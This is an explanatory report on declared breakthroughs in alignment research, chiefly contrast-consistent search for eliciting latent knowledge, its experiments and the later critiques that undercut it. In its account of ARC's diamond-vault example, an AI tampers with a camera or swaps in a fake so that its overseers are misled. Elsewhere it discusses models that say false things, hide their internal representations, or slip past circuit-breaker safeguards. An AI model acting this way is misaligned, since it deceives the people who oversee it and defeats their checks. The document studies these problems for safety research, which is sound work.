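# Declared breakthroughs in AI alignment research: what became of them and what predicted follow-through

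## What counts as a declared breakthrough, and as follow-through?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems that may outperform those people. Developers train today's systems largely by having them imitate human text and then rewarding the outputs that human raters like. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to please raters may make mistakes the raters cannot detect.

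People occasionally announce or greet a result in AI alignment research as a turning point. Some of these results changed how companies train their models. Others led to many papers in a short time and little else, and a few turned out not to show what their admirers had thought. Telling them apart years later requires some defined terms, including some from machine learning.

### Some machine-learning background

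A language model is a program that predicts text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". Developers turn a language model into a chatbot with further training. The research group EleutherAI notes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the most likely continuation of a text is not always true, because people often say false things.

The model is a neural network, which does a long series of calculations on its input. Each stage produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. The activations for the film review "I could not stop smiling" tend to differ in a consistent way from those for "I walked out after an hour", because the reviewer's mood helps the model predict the text that follows.

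A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses such differences. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total is above zero. With activations of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, so the probe classifies the review as favourable. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

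A probe's weights can be trained with or without labels. With labels, people first mark, say, a thousand reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and a computer adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs match the labels. Without labels, the computer relies only on structure in the activations. It might sort the reviews into two clusters, and someone then checks which cluster holds the favourable ones. People can label film reviews easily, but Collin Burns argued in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge…" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, a companion post to the 2022 paper, that human judgement becomes inadequate where alignment gets hard, because people cannot assess the complicated claims a superhuman system might make. This is the reason for the interest in contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method in that paper, which trains a probe for truth without labels.

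A baseline is the simpler or older method that a new one has to beat. For CCS, the obvious baseline was to ask the model the question and take its answer. CCS beat that by about 4% on average, and a LessWrong post from the time, *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, complains that this headline gain is too small.

An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in kind from the training data. For example, a probe trained on film reviews might be tested on hotel complaints and fail because it relied on words like "plot". Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran larger tests of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods that did well on safety benchmarks. The improvements from the best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, to multi-turn audits of the models' behaviour,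 and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

### Who declares a breakthrough

A declared breakthrough is a result that its authors, or named and informed readers, publicly presented at the time as a turning point for alignment. Requiring a dated statement guards against hindsight, which makes it easy to remember a failed result as overhyped and a successful one as predictable.

In *AISN #45*, its newsletter's review of 2024, the non-profit Center for AI Safety described its own work on circuit breakers, a technique for interrupting a model's harmful outputs, as "breakthrough research". It reported that contestants in a prize competition needed twenty thousand attempts to get past the technique. This counts as a declared breakthrough whether or not the technique deserved the description.

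Praise is harder to classify when it is more about a problem than a result. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get at information a model represents internally, whether or not that information appears in its output. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)* called the CCS paper exciting news and added that a solution to this problem "would dwarf all other AI safety accomplishments". The quoted praise is for a solution that nobody had yet, though a hurried reader could take it as a verdict on the paper.

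Burns claimed less for CCS than some readers did. The companion post describes CCS as a prototype and lists things the paper does not show, including that the method can catch a model that is actively deceiving people or that it is ready for real applications. Readers can therefore declare a breakthrough where the author made only a hedged claim. Both claims then need follow-up, because the author's may hold up even if the larger one fails.

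### Levels of follow-through

Follow-through is whatever a result led to. It comes in degrees, and a sensible way to rank them is by how much the people who use the result have at stake in it.

1. Cited. Other papers mention the result. This costs almost nothing, and refutations count too. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) cite the CCS paper in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* in order to prove that arbitrary features, and not only knowledge, pass its consistency test.
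2. Independently replicated. People with no part in the original work rerun the experiment, preferably on other models, and get the same result.
3. Extended. Others build a new version. EleutherAI described its own project on latent knowledge as building on the work of Burns and colleagues.
4. Used by others for a task of their own. Here the method has become a tool, and its users care about something else. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes AI agents that reduced privacy violations in models; the team measured progress with three public benchmarks, ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench and PrivacyLens.
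5. Used on deployed models. Developers apply the method to systems they release. This is adoption, the strongest form of follow-through.

A result need not reach these levels in order. A company can invent a method, put it into its product and publish afterwards, with no outside replication at any point. The boundary of the top level is also unclear, because laboratories run experiments at commercial scale that never become products.

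Whether people still believe the original claim is a separate question, since a paper may collect hundreds of citations from researchers who think it is wrong. A method can also fail while its idea lasts, as with CCS. The idea was that if a statement is true, its negation is false, so one can search for something inside the model that follows this rule. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the existing methods for discovering latent knowledge without labels, including CCS, were insufficient because they tended to find whatever feature was most prominent.

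Two years after that verdict, the use of logical consistency in place of labels turned up in different machinery. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), with Burns among the co-authors, dropped the probe and had the model label a set of examples itself. Their algorithm scores a candidate set of labels in two ways. It checks logical consistency, so that two different answers to the same problem cannot both count as correct. It also measures mutual predictability: for each example, how probable does the model find this label, given all the other labelled examples? In symbols the measure is a sum over examples,

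Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples),

where xᵢ is the input and yᵢ its label. The algorithm adds labels one at a time, decides whether to keep each according to its effect on the score, and finally trains the model on the finished set. On three benchmarks, covering common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness, the results matched training on the datasets' own labels and beat training on labels from crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues went on to train a chat assistant from the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and it outperformed a counterpart that relied on human supervision. This was a production-scale experiment, which is a long way up the scale but still short of adoption.

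The later algorithm shares the earlier method's weakness. It can only elicit concepts that are already salient to the model, so it cannot discover, in the paper's example, that someone happens to prefer poems about the sun. Counting a breakthrough as followed through because its idea survived is also a lenient standard. An idea as broad as using consistency in place of labels will probably reappear somewhere, and it is hard to say how much of the later work would have happened without the earlier paper.

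### Why success is hard to see

Alignment researchers often can't determine whether a method works, as people can in much of engineering, because they lack ground truth, a known right answer to check results against. How serious this problem is depends on the type of work.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguished three kinds of research by how people can judge the results. Some research has a clear number to improve, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Ordinary science mostly has no single number, but it has experiments and sometimes formal proofs, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly strong record of judging it. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment work in this second group and calls it empirical alignment research. Conceptual research has neither experiments nor proofs to settle it, so people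 reach a view by thinking and arguing and can't check it against a later result. Philosophy and futurism are the standard examples, and within alignment Carlsmith adds threat models, overall strategies and proposals that nobody can test yet. Disagreement in these areas is widespread and persistent, which makes human judgments about them unreliable.

The boundary between conceptual and empirical work shifts over time. Proposals from 2018 to supervise AI by having systems debate each other began as conceptual work, and better models have since made some hypotheses in this area testable.

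The distinction is useful, but the difficulty can also arise within a single experiment. The CCS work was empirical. It fed questions to a model, recorded the activations, and counted correct classifications. But people already knew the answers to those questions, while the long-term aim was to recover knowledge that people do not have. Burns acknowledged the gap and called the work "bottlenecked on good evaluation setups". High accuracy on the known answers was a proxy for success at the long-term aim, and how good a proxy it was remained open to argument.

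That gap is still open in 2026. Chen and colleagues had their AI agents work on deception, sycophancy and similar failures because public benchmarks exist for them. They contrasted these failures with problems that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. On the measurable failures, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. When Anthropic presented this work, it still called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

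Any count of follow-through will make methods that improve benchmark scores look more successful, because developers can check them before adopting them. They can't do this for methods aimed at the part of the problem nobody can measure. Some of the difference in apparent success reflects merit and some reflects how easy the improvement is to measure, and the counts alone don't separate the two.

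### Two instruments for looking back

The field regularly reviews its past work in two ways, both informal. LessWrong, a discussion forum where alignment researchers post much of their work, has held an annual review since 2019. Users re-examine posts that are one to two years old to see which still have value "after initial hype fades". A post needs two preliminary votes to enter a month of discussion and at least one written review to reach the final ballot. Each voter then has 500 points to distribute, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, published in February 2026, 363 people voted. Of the 4,826 posts that users had written in 2024, 671 received nominations, 196 got a review and a positive vote total, and 50 earned a place in the permanent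 display.

About one post in a hundred gets through, but those posts have not necessarily been shown to be true. In the comments on *Are we full of bullshit?*, the December 2025 announcement of that round, one user objected that the process makes no attempt to falsify anything and suggested an "anti-review" for posts that had been popular and turned out false. Another replied that subtracting the review results from the original upvotes already gives such a list. Critics also face an awkward incentive, because even a hostile first review helps a post reach the ballot.

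*Review AI Alignment posts…* (2023) asked forum users to help design a proper review process for the field, and acknowledged that shared standards of quality are hard to create in such a young field. In the discussion below the post, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, expected forum reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing and to engage poorly with its technical details. The research Shah felt more optimistic about mostly appeared in papers anyway, and Shah gave feedback on it in private.

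The rankings partly support this. The report that posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge came fourth in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. Burns's companion post came 50th in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, just high enough to be displayed. Scott Emmons's analysis of what drove the performance of CCS came 64th in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, too low to be displayed. The forum's showcase therefore includes Burns's original pitch for CCS but omits one of the main technical objections, although the site does show well-received critical reviews beside featured posts.

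The other exercise is a yearly survey by Arb Research. Its third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, sorts some 800 links into research agendas, covers the year to the end of November 2025, and keeps a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive. It includes papers as well as posts, which partly answers Shah's complaint. The compilers say they are not specialists in most of the areas, spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and mostly captured work that is easy to write up as a paper. They also left out policy, misuse and much else. A commenter from the company AE Studio reported that the three outputs listed for its agenda had working links but invented titles, and that a critique listed beside them did not seem to exist.

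The forum vote and Arb's 2025 survey can give very different results. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Voters ranked *Towards Monosemanticity*, a prominent 2023 paper on these networks, 74th, yet the survey lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, the agenda that includes them, and only nine under extracting latent knowledge. The vote measures esteem among forum users and the survey measures research activity, but neither measures whether a method works.

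### The choice of cases

Tracing a result over several years requires a dated declaration, a claim specific enough to test, and later work by people other than the authors. Few results have all three. The cases compared below are CCS, sparse autoencoders, a group of theorems about reasoning agents, and plans for supervising AI stronger than its supervisors. The report also includes methods that did reach production models.

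These cases are not a fair sample, because they are the ones people remember. Researchers write post-mortems of famous disappointments, and companies describe the methods used in their products, but hardly anyone writes up a result that gathered forty citations and faded, so the sample over-represents famous failures and successes and leaves out middling results. Well-known methods are also tested more. Researchers produced proofs and experiments against CCS partly because so many people had heard of it, and an obscure method with the same flaw might still be unrefuted. The failure rate among these cases is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate among all comparable results. A dataset of 521 safety contributions offers a wider sample for comparison.

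Differences in openness also distort the record of follow-through. Anyone can trace work done on public models and debated on public forums, but a company can adopt or drop a method without announcing it. Any count of adopted methods is therefore a minimum, because laboratories may be using methods that have no public record of use.

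## What did contrast-consistent search claim?

Contrast-consistent search addressed a version of a problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, had set out a year earlier. In December 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how developers could get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. ARC considered this open problem "central to alignment".

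### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI is a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. People rate samples of the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan with the best-rated footage. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted footage.

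Some terrible plans would still produce footage that looks good. For example, the AI might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. But the predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly without representing, in some sense, that someone would tamper with the camera, so the information people need is already inside the model.

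An obvious way to find out what the predictor knows is to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on easy cases, where people know the answer, and hope that it stayed honest on the hard ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts what the predictor knows into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. In the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favor the honest one. They give different answers only when the footage is misleading, which is when the answer matters. Any mistakes in the human labels favor the simulator, because it reproduces them.

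ARC wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so its researchers rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one plausible situation where it would fail. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to a solution or understand clearly why the problem was hard.

In December 2022, Burns and colleagues at Berkeley and Peking University studied the same question experimentally, testing how much they could recover from existing models using existing datasets. They also dropped the human labels that the reporter depends on. Training without labels doesn't reward a probe for copying human mistakes, but a model may still represent what people believe, and a method without labels could find that instead of the truth.

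### How the method works

Instead of labels, the method uses the rule that the answer to a clear yes-no question cannot be both "yes" and "no". The researchers reasoned that few properties of a sentence other than truth would follow this rule.

The researchers first build contrast pairs. The question "Are cats mammals?" becomes two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". For film reviews, the two answers might be "positive" and "negative". One text in each pair is true, but the method uses no labels showing which. The model processes both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each. They never change the model.

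The two texts differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word, and a probe could easily latch onto the word. Normalisation is meant to prevent this. The researchers average the activations of all the "yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same separately for the "no" texts. Suppose that one activation has these values for two questions, the first with the correct answer "yes" and the second with the correct answer "no":

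| Text | True? | Before | Average for that word | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, "yes" | Yes | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Question 1, "no" | No | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Question 2, "yes" | No | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Question 2, "no" | Yes | 3 | 2 | +1 |

Before normalisation, a high value meant only that the text ended in "yes". Afterwards, the true texts had positive values and the false ones had negative values. Real activations number in the thousands and are far messier, but the researchers wanted normalisation to have this effect.

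A linear probe then takes a weighted sum of the normalised activations, adds a constant, and applies a sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues treat this value as the probability that the text is true. Each pair therefore yields two probabilities, p(yes) for the text that answers "yes" and p(no) for the text that answers "no".

Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the probe is from behaving as intended. The loss for CCS has two parts:

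consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Four examples show why the method needs both:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
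| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the probe strongly favors "yes", and the loss is low. In the second, it gives "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question. Those answers are perfectly consistent, so only the confidence loss penalizes them. In the third row, the probe contradicts itself by rating both answers as probably true, and both losses are high. In the last row, it rates both answers as false, so the confidence loss is zero but the consistency loss is high.

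The researchers averaged the total over all contrast pairs, trained the probe from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question with the finished probe, they averaged its two estimates that the answer is "yes":

½ [p(yes) + (1 − p(no))]

For the first row this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. A result above 0.5 counts as a "yes" if a high number means "true".

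### Which side means "true"?

The loss cannot show whether that proviso holds. Swapping the probabilities in the first row, to 0.2 and 0.9, leaves the total at 0.05. In the normalisation example, a weight of +2 gives the true texts a probability of about 0.88 and the false texts about 0.12. A weight of −2 reverses these probabilities and gives exactly the same loss. Training therefore sorts the texts into two groups, but the resulting probe may detect falsehood instead of truth.

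Burns and colleagues dealt with this by using the test set's labels. They computed accuracy under both readings of the probe and reported the higher one, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would score 70%, and no probe could score below 50%. The baseline, which was the model's own answers, could still score below 50%.

This is one binary choice per test set, and a few labelled examples would usually settle it. If a probe guesses independently at random on 400 questions, taking the better reading raises its expected score only from 50% to about 52%. The gain can be much larger if the probe has found some other property that is negatively correlated with the truth. The choice also qualifies the claim that the method works without supervision, because calculating the reported accuracies required labels even though training didn't.

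The paper's appendix describes a way around the problem. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" then gives a false statement, while "or" gives a true one. Feeding these combinations to the model would show which group contains the true statements, as long as the model also represents the truth of combined statements. The researchers said this was possible in principle but did not use it in their evaluations.

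### What the experiments found

The team tested six language models on ten datasets, which covered review sentiment, news topics, logical inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from most datasets, used 60% for training and 40% for testing, and phrased each task in about nine ways. The models were small by current standards and varied in design. GPT-J was the only one built like today's chatbots, which produce text one piece at a time.

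As the main baseline, the team took whichever of the two options the model found more probable. Models often lean towards one option whatever the question, so the researchers also calibrated these answers by shifting the threshold until half came out each way. At the other end, a probe trained with labels gave a rough ceiling for what the activations could yield. Accuracies are percentages:

| Model | Calibrated answers | CCS | Probe with labels |
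|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| **Average of these five** | **67.2** | **71.2** | **83.7** |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. This is a fair reason, since that training gave T0's own answers an advantage unrelated to the merits of either method. Including T0 would shrink CCS's average lead from 4 points to about 1.2.

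The lead also depends heavily on one model. CCS beat T5's answers by almost 13 points, but its average lead across the other four models was just under 2. Calibration alone raised the accuracy of the models' answers from 62.8% to 67.2%, slightly more than CCS then added. CCS closed only about a quarter of the gap between the calibrated answers and the probe trained with labels. It was a modest success as a way to get more accurate answers, but the researchers had not set out to beat the models' answers. The surprising result was that a probe trained without labels could compete with them.

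CCS was less sensitive to wording than the calibrated answers were. Across rephrasings of the same task, the standard deviation of accuracy was 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 points for the calibrated answers.

The experiment closest to ARC's problem tried to make models say false things. The researchers put a string of absurd questions and answers before each task, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then give false answers too, even if it represents the right answer internally. The result with UnifiedQA looked as they had hoped. The accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

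This evidence is weaker than it looks. UnifiedQA was the only model that the absurd text clearly misled, and two of the other four models in the averages answered more accurately with it. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues also report that opening text with *correct* answers had much the same effect, so the text may have confused UnifiedQA by being unlike its training data. They did find a hint of imitation, because numbers became more likely outputs after an opening full of numerical answers. The resistance of CCS also depended on where in the network they read the activations. Its accuracy held up on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on those from the decoder, which produces the output.

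A different test gave a larger gap between activations and outputs. The researchers took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks, gave it Amazon reviews with no blanks to fill, and placed the word "positive" or "negative" early in the text. This made the outputs at the end of the text unlikely to express the answer. An adapted method for reading those outputs was right 71.6% of the time, while CCS was right 93.7% of the time. CCS can therefore recover information that a model's outputs barely convey. But the researchers had arranged for the outputs to be unhelpful, which is quite different from a model that represents the truth internally but outputs something else.

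They also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This suggested to the researchers that models might use a single representation of truth across many tasks. They normalised the activations separately for each dataset, which helped the probe somewhat on new datasets.

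The researchers also tested a simple clustering method that doesn't use the consistency loss. They subtracted each "no" text's normalised activations from those of its "yes" partner, found the direction in which these differences varied most, and split the pairs into two groups along it. This averaged 70.1% accuracy, about a point below CCS. They took the result as a sign that truth is a prominent feature and therefore easy to find. It equally suggests that CCS's accuracy came mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the logic in the loss, a possibility that critics later pursued.

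The paper also acknowledges that CCS can succeed only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it, and that the researchers did not know when those conditions hold.

### What Burns hoped to do next

In the companion post, Burns presented CCS as one part of a larger plan and explained why, in its existing form, it probably would not find the beliefs of a model much more capable than people. The method was unreliable, and it might also have nothing to find, because a very capable model could contain a great deal of knowledge without ever computing whether a particular English sentence is true. Similarly, the game-playing system MuZero has superhuman concepts of its games that are not connected to language.

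The other worry was again the human simulator. A model trained to predict human text is likely to represent what a person would say. People who believe a statement generally disbelieve its negation, so a probe for human opinion could also achieve a low loss. Burns suspected that the models of 2022 might represent only what people believe to be true, which would make accuracy on known answers a poor proxy for the long-term aim.

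Burns proposed finding all the candidates and then choosing among them. A model would probably represent only a few properties that behave like truth, because constantly tracking what, say, Bill Gates would believe is of little use. Repeated searches could list the candidates, and ten yes-or-no distinctions would be enough to narrow even 1,024 of them down to one. Researchers could separate the model's beliefs from human opinion by using questions too hard for any person. On these questions, the probe for human opinion should stay near 50%, while the probe for the model's beliefs should give a confident answer.

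That last step is vulnerable to ARC's own example. Someone who watches doctored footage of a diamond is sure the diamond is there, rather than around 50% confident. Burns's test works on questions where people know that they don't know the answer, but the human simulator is most dangerous where people are confidently wrong. Burns was not committed to the details and expected some of the hypotheses to fail. The plan also assumed that the model would not try to obscure its internal representations, which excludes one of the situations where people most want such a method.

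### How people received it

The best-known endorsement came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk with a reputation for pessimism about alignment research, who called the paper "Very Dignified Work!" The quotation appears in a review written for LessWrong's retrospective on 2022 and posted under Burns's companion post. The reviewer also reported that OpenAI's alignment team was "very excited" about the paper. The reviewer had expected the approach to fail, was pleasantly surprised, and recalled that many others were surprised too. Within two months of the paper's release, LessWrong carried an interview with Burns and a request for ideas for extending the method. The academic response was more ordinary, with ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepting the paper as a poster.

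None of this is quite an announcement that alignment had reached a turning point. Yudkowsky was complimenting the quality of the effort, and the report about OpenAI is second-hand and names nobody. Burns and colleagues called their own results "an initial step". Burns came closest to declaring a breakthrough in the companion post, arguing that the paper had overturned a common intuition. Burns thought researchers had neglected methods without labels because making a model truthful with no human supervision seemed more or less impossible, and that the paper showed this intuition to be "basically incorrect". Burns also compared the achievement, loosely, to "unsupervised mind reading". CCS therefore qualifies as a declared breakthrough mainly for opening a direction of research, and much less for solving the problem ARC had posed.

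Scott Emmons, a safety researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, later offered three guesses about why the paper had gone viral (*All of Scott Emmons's Comments + Replies*, Alignment Forum). He had also written one of the main critiques of CCS. His first guess was that the paper followed ARC's report while the problem was still new and exciting. The second was that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, was arguably the leading area of alignment research, and both Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research had bet heavily on it. Finally, he thought people wanted CCS to work because it turned truth into clear mathematics and offered hope that the project of human rationality might also help with alignment.

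Emmons called these guesses speculation, and no one seems to have tested them. They fit the dates, and they would help explain why a 4-point average gain attracted so much attention. In a reply to Emmons, Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, objected to the word "interpretability". He pointed out that someone can train a probe to separate true statements from false ones without learning anything more about how the model works.

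## Did contrast-consistent search hold up?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) did not hold up as a way to find out what a model knows. Language models' activations do carry information about truth, and contrast pairs help extract it. But tests during 2023 showed that the consistency rule contributed little and that the method finds whatever contrast is most prominent in the data, which may not be truth. One group of testers, at Google DeepMind, had originally wanted to build a deception detector with CCS. The LessWrong curator who featured the group's findings knew of dozens of people who had wanted to do similar research.

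### What the consistency rule contributed

In May 2023, Emmons reexamined the CCS paper's own comparison with simpler methods. One of them, principal component analysis (PCA), splits the pairs along the direction in which their differences vary most. Another looks for a direction that separates the differences into two clusters. They reached 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy, respectively. These ratios slightly overstate how close the methods came, because random guessing would reach 70% of CCS's accuracy. The simpler methods achieved roughly nine-tenths of CCS's improvement over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs accounted for almost all of the performance, although the researchers he spoke to usually credited the loss.

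Some algebra, which Emmons credits to Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, helps to explain why the results were so close. Let x be the value of a "yes" text along some direction in the activations, and y the value of its "no" partner. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(x − y) = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy],

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the values lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last is large when x and y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA looks for the direction with the greatest variance, so it rewards much the same things as CCS without anyone having to write down a rule about truth.

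*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested the two halves of the loss separately on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Average accuracy was about 96% with both halves, 94% with the confidence loss alone and 65% with the consistency loss alone. The consistency loss, which requires a statement and its negation to have opposite truth values, was therefore almost unnecessary. The confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and with well-made contrast pairs the difference between true and false is often one of them.

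### Comparison with random probes

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, tested untrained probes with random weights. Roger scored them as the CCS paper had, taking the more accurate of each probe's two readings. On some easy datasets they averaged 75% accuracy. This is possible when many activations carry some information about the answer, because almost any weighted sum of them then picks up part of it. A fair baseline for CCS on those datasets is therefore 75% rather than 50%. Burns replied in the comments that CCS still did much better, since going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth.

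Roger also checked whether CCS had found one special direction. He trained a probe, then a second perpendicular to it, a third perpendicular to both, and so on twenty times. Accuracy hardly fell. With UnifiedQA, the model on which CCS had done best, it went from 92% to 91% once the first direction was excluded. This cast doubt on Burns's plan to list a handful of truth-like candidates and choose among them.

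Burns answered that twenty perpendicular probes might all sort statements in the same way. For example, suppose every true statement has the activations (1, 1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, −1). Three perpendicular probes, each reading one of the three numbers, would all sort the statements perfectly, even though there is only one property to find. Another of Roger's experiments supports Burns's explanation. When Roger removed the single direction that runs from the average false statement to the average true one, both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50% accuracy. We can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether probes sort statements in the same way, because two probes that are each right 90% of the time may or may not make the same mistakes.

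A further result is harder to reconcile with the theory behind CCS. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4 has a loss of

0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20.

On questions outside the training set, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this. They often rated "yes" and "no" as both true or both false, but they were usually more confident about the right answer, so their averaged verdict was still correct. Burns pointed out that a method without labels can always train on the questions people want answered, and that accuracy matters more than loss. That is a fair defence of CCS as a sorting method, but it doesn't support the argument that CCS finds truth because truth is consistent, since these probes were accurate without being consistent.

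Some of Roger's findings supported CCS. One probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes, so the method was not just detecting a different quirk in each dataset. But with GPT-J, accuracy sometimes dropped when he added a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer. The drop was smaller when he read activations from eight layers before the last. Roger suspected that the last layer of such a model keeps mainly the information used to predict the next word.

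### Sentences with "not" in them

The original experiments mostly used questions with answers attached. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They ran two experiments on LLaMA-30B, one with labels and one without, which are easy to conflate when describing the paper.

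The experiment with labels tested a different method, from earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell. Probes trained on affirmative statements were right about 82% of the time on new scientific facts. On negated versions of those facts they scored between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative facts and several hundred labelled negations about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that goes along with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

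The researchers trained CCS probes on the pairs of statements and negations. The probes reached very low losses, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the model's last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect the word "not". Such a probe is perfectly consistent and confident because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation.

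Normalisation should have prevented this. *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* had warned in December 2022, the month the method appeared, that it might not. The result has a technical weakness, though, because the published figures come from a small neural network rather than a linear probe. Such a network can combine activations in more complicated ways, so it can still detect much more than a linear probe after the averages are subtracted. Levinstein and Herrmann reported similar outcomes across the variants they tried. On simple statements about which country a city is in, however, Schouten and Bloem got 99% from linear CCS probes. CCS can therefore work on plain statements, but its loss can be low even when it has failed.

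Levinstein and Herrmann also raised a problem that better normalisation would not fix. A probe for truth combined with any other property, such as being commonly believed, can be as coherent as a probe for truth alone. The probability that a statement is true *and* commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false *or* not commonly believed, is always 1. Stricter rules of probability exclude some of these alternatives, but far from all.

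The problem with negation turned out to be solvable with labeled data, but CCS had been interesting because it didn't need labels. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports that models encode truth together with whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and describes a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

### The DeepMind tests

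In December 2023 the DeepMind group went after the mechanism itself. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar and colleagues, begins with a theorem whose proof takes three lines. Pick any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest. Now consider a probe that outputs p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, and put these values into the CCS loss:

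consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

final answer = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The probe has the lowest loss possible, and its final answer to every question is the arbitrary feature. A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Whatever loss a probe has, some other probe has the same loss and gives any set of answers one likes. (This needs a small correction to the confidence loss, which otherwise favours outputs near 0 over outputs near 1.)

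The theorem proves that the loss cannot single out truth, but not that training will find the letter-counting probe, or even that a linear probe could express it, since the model may not represent the number of letters in a usable way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. The probe that training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations, so the case for CCS has to rest on experiments.

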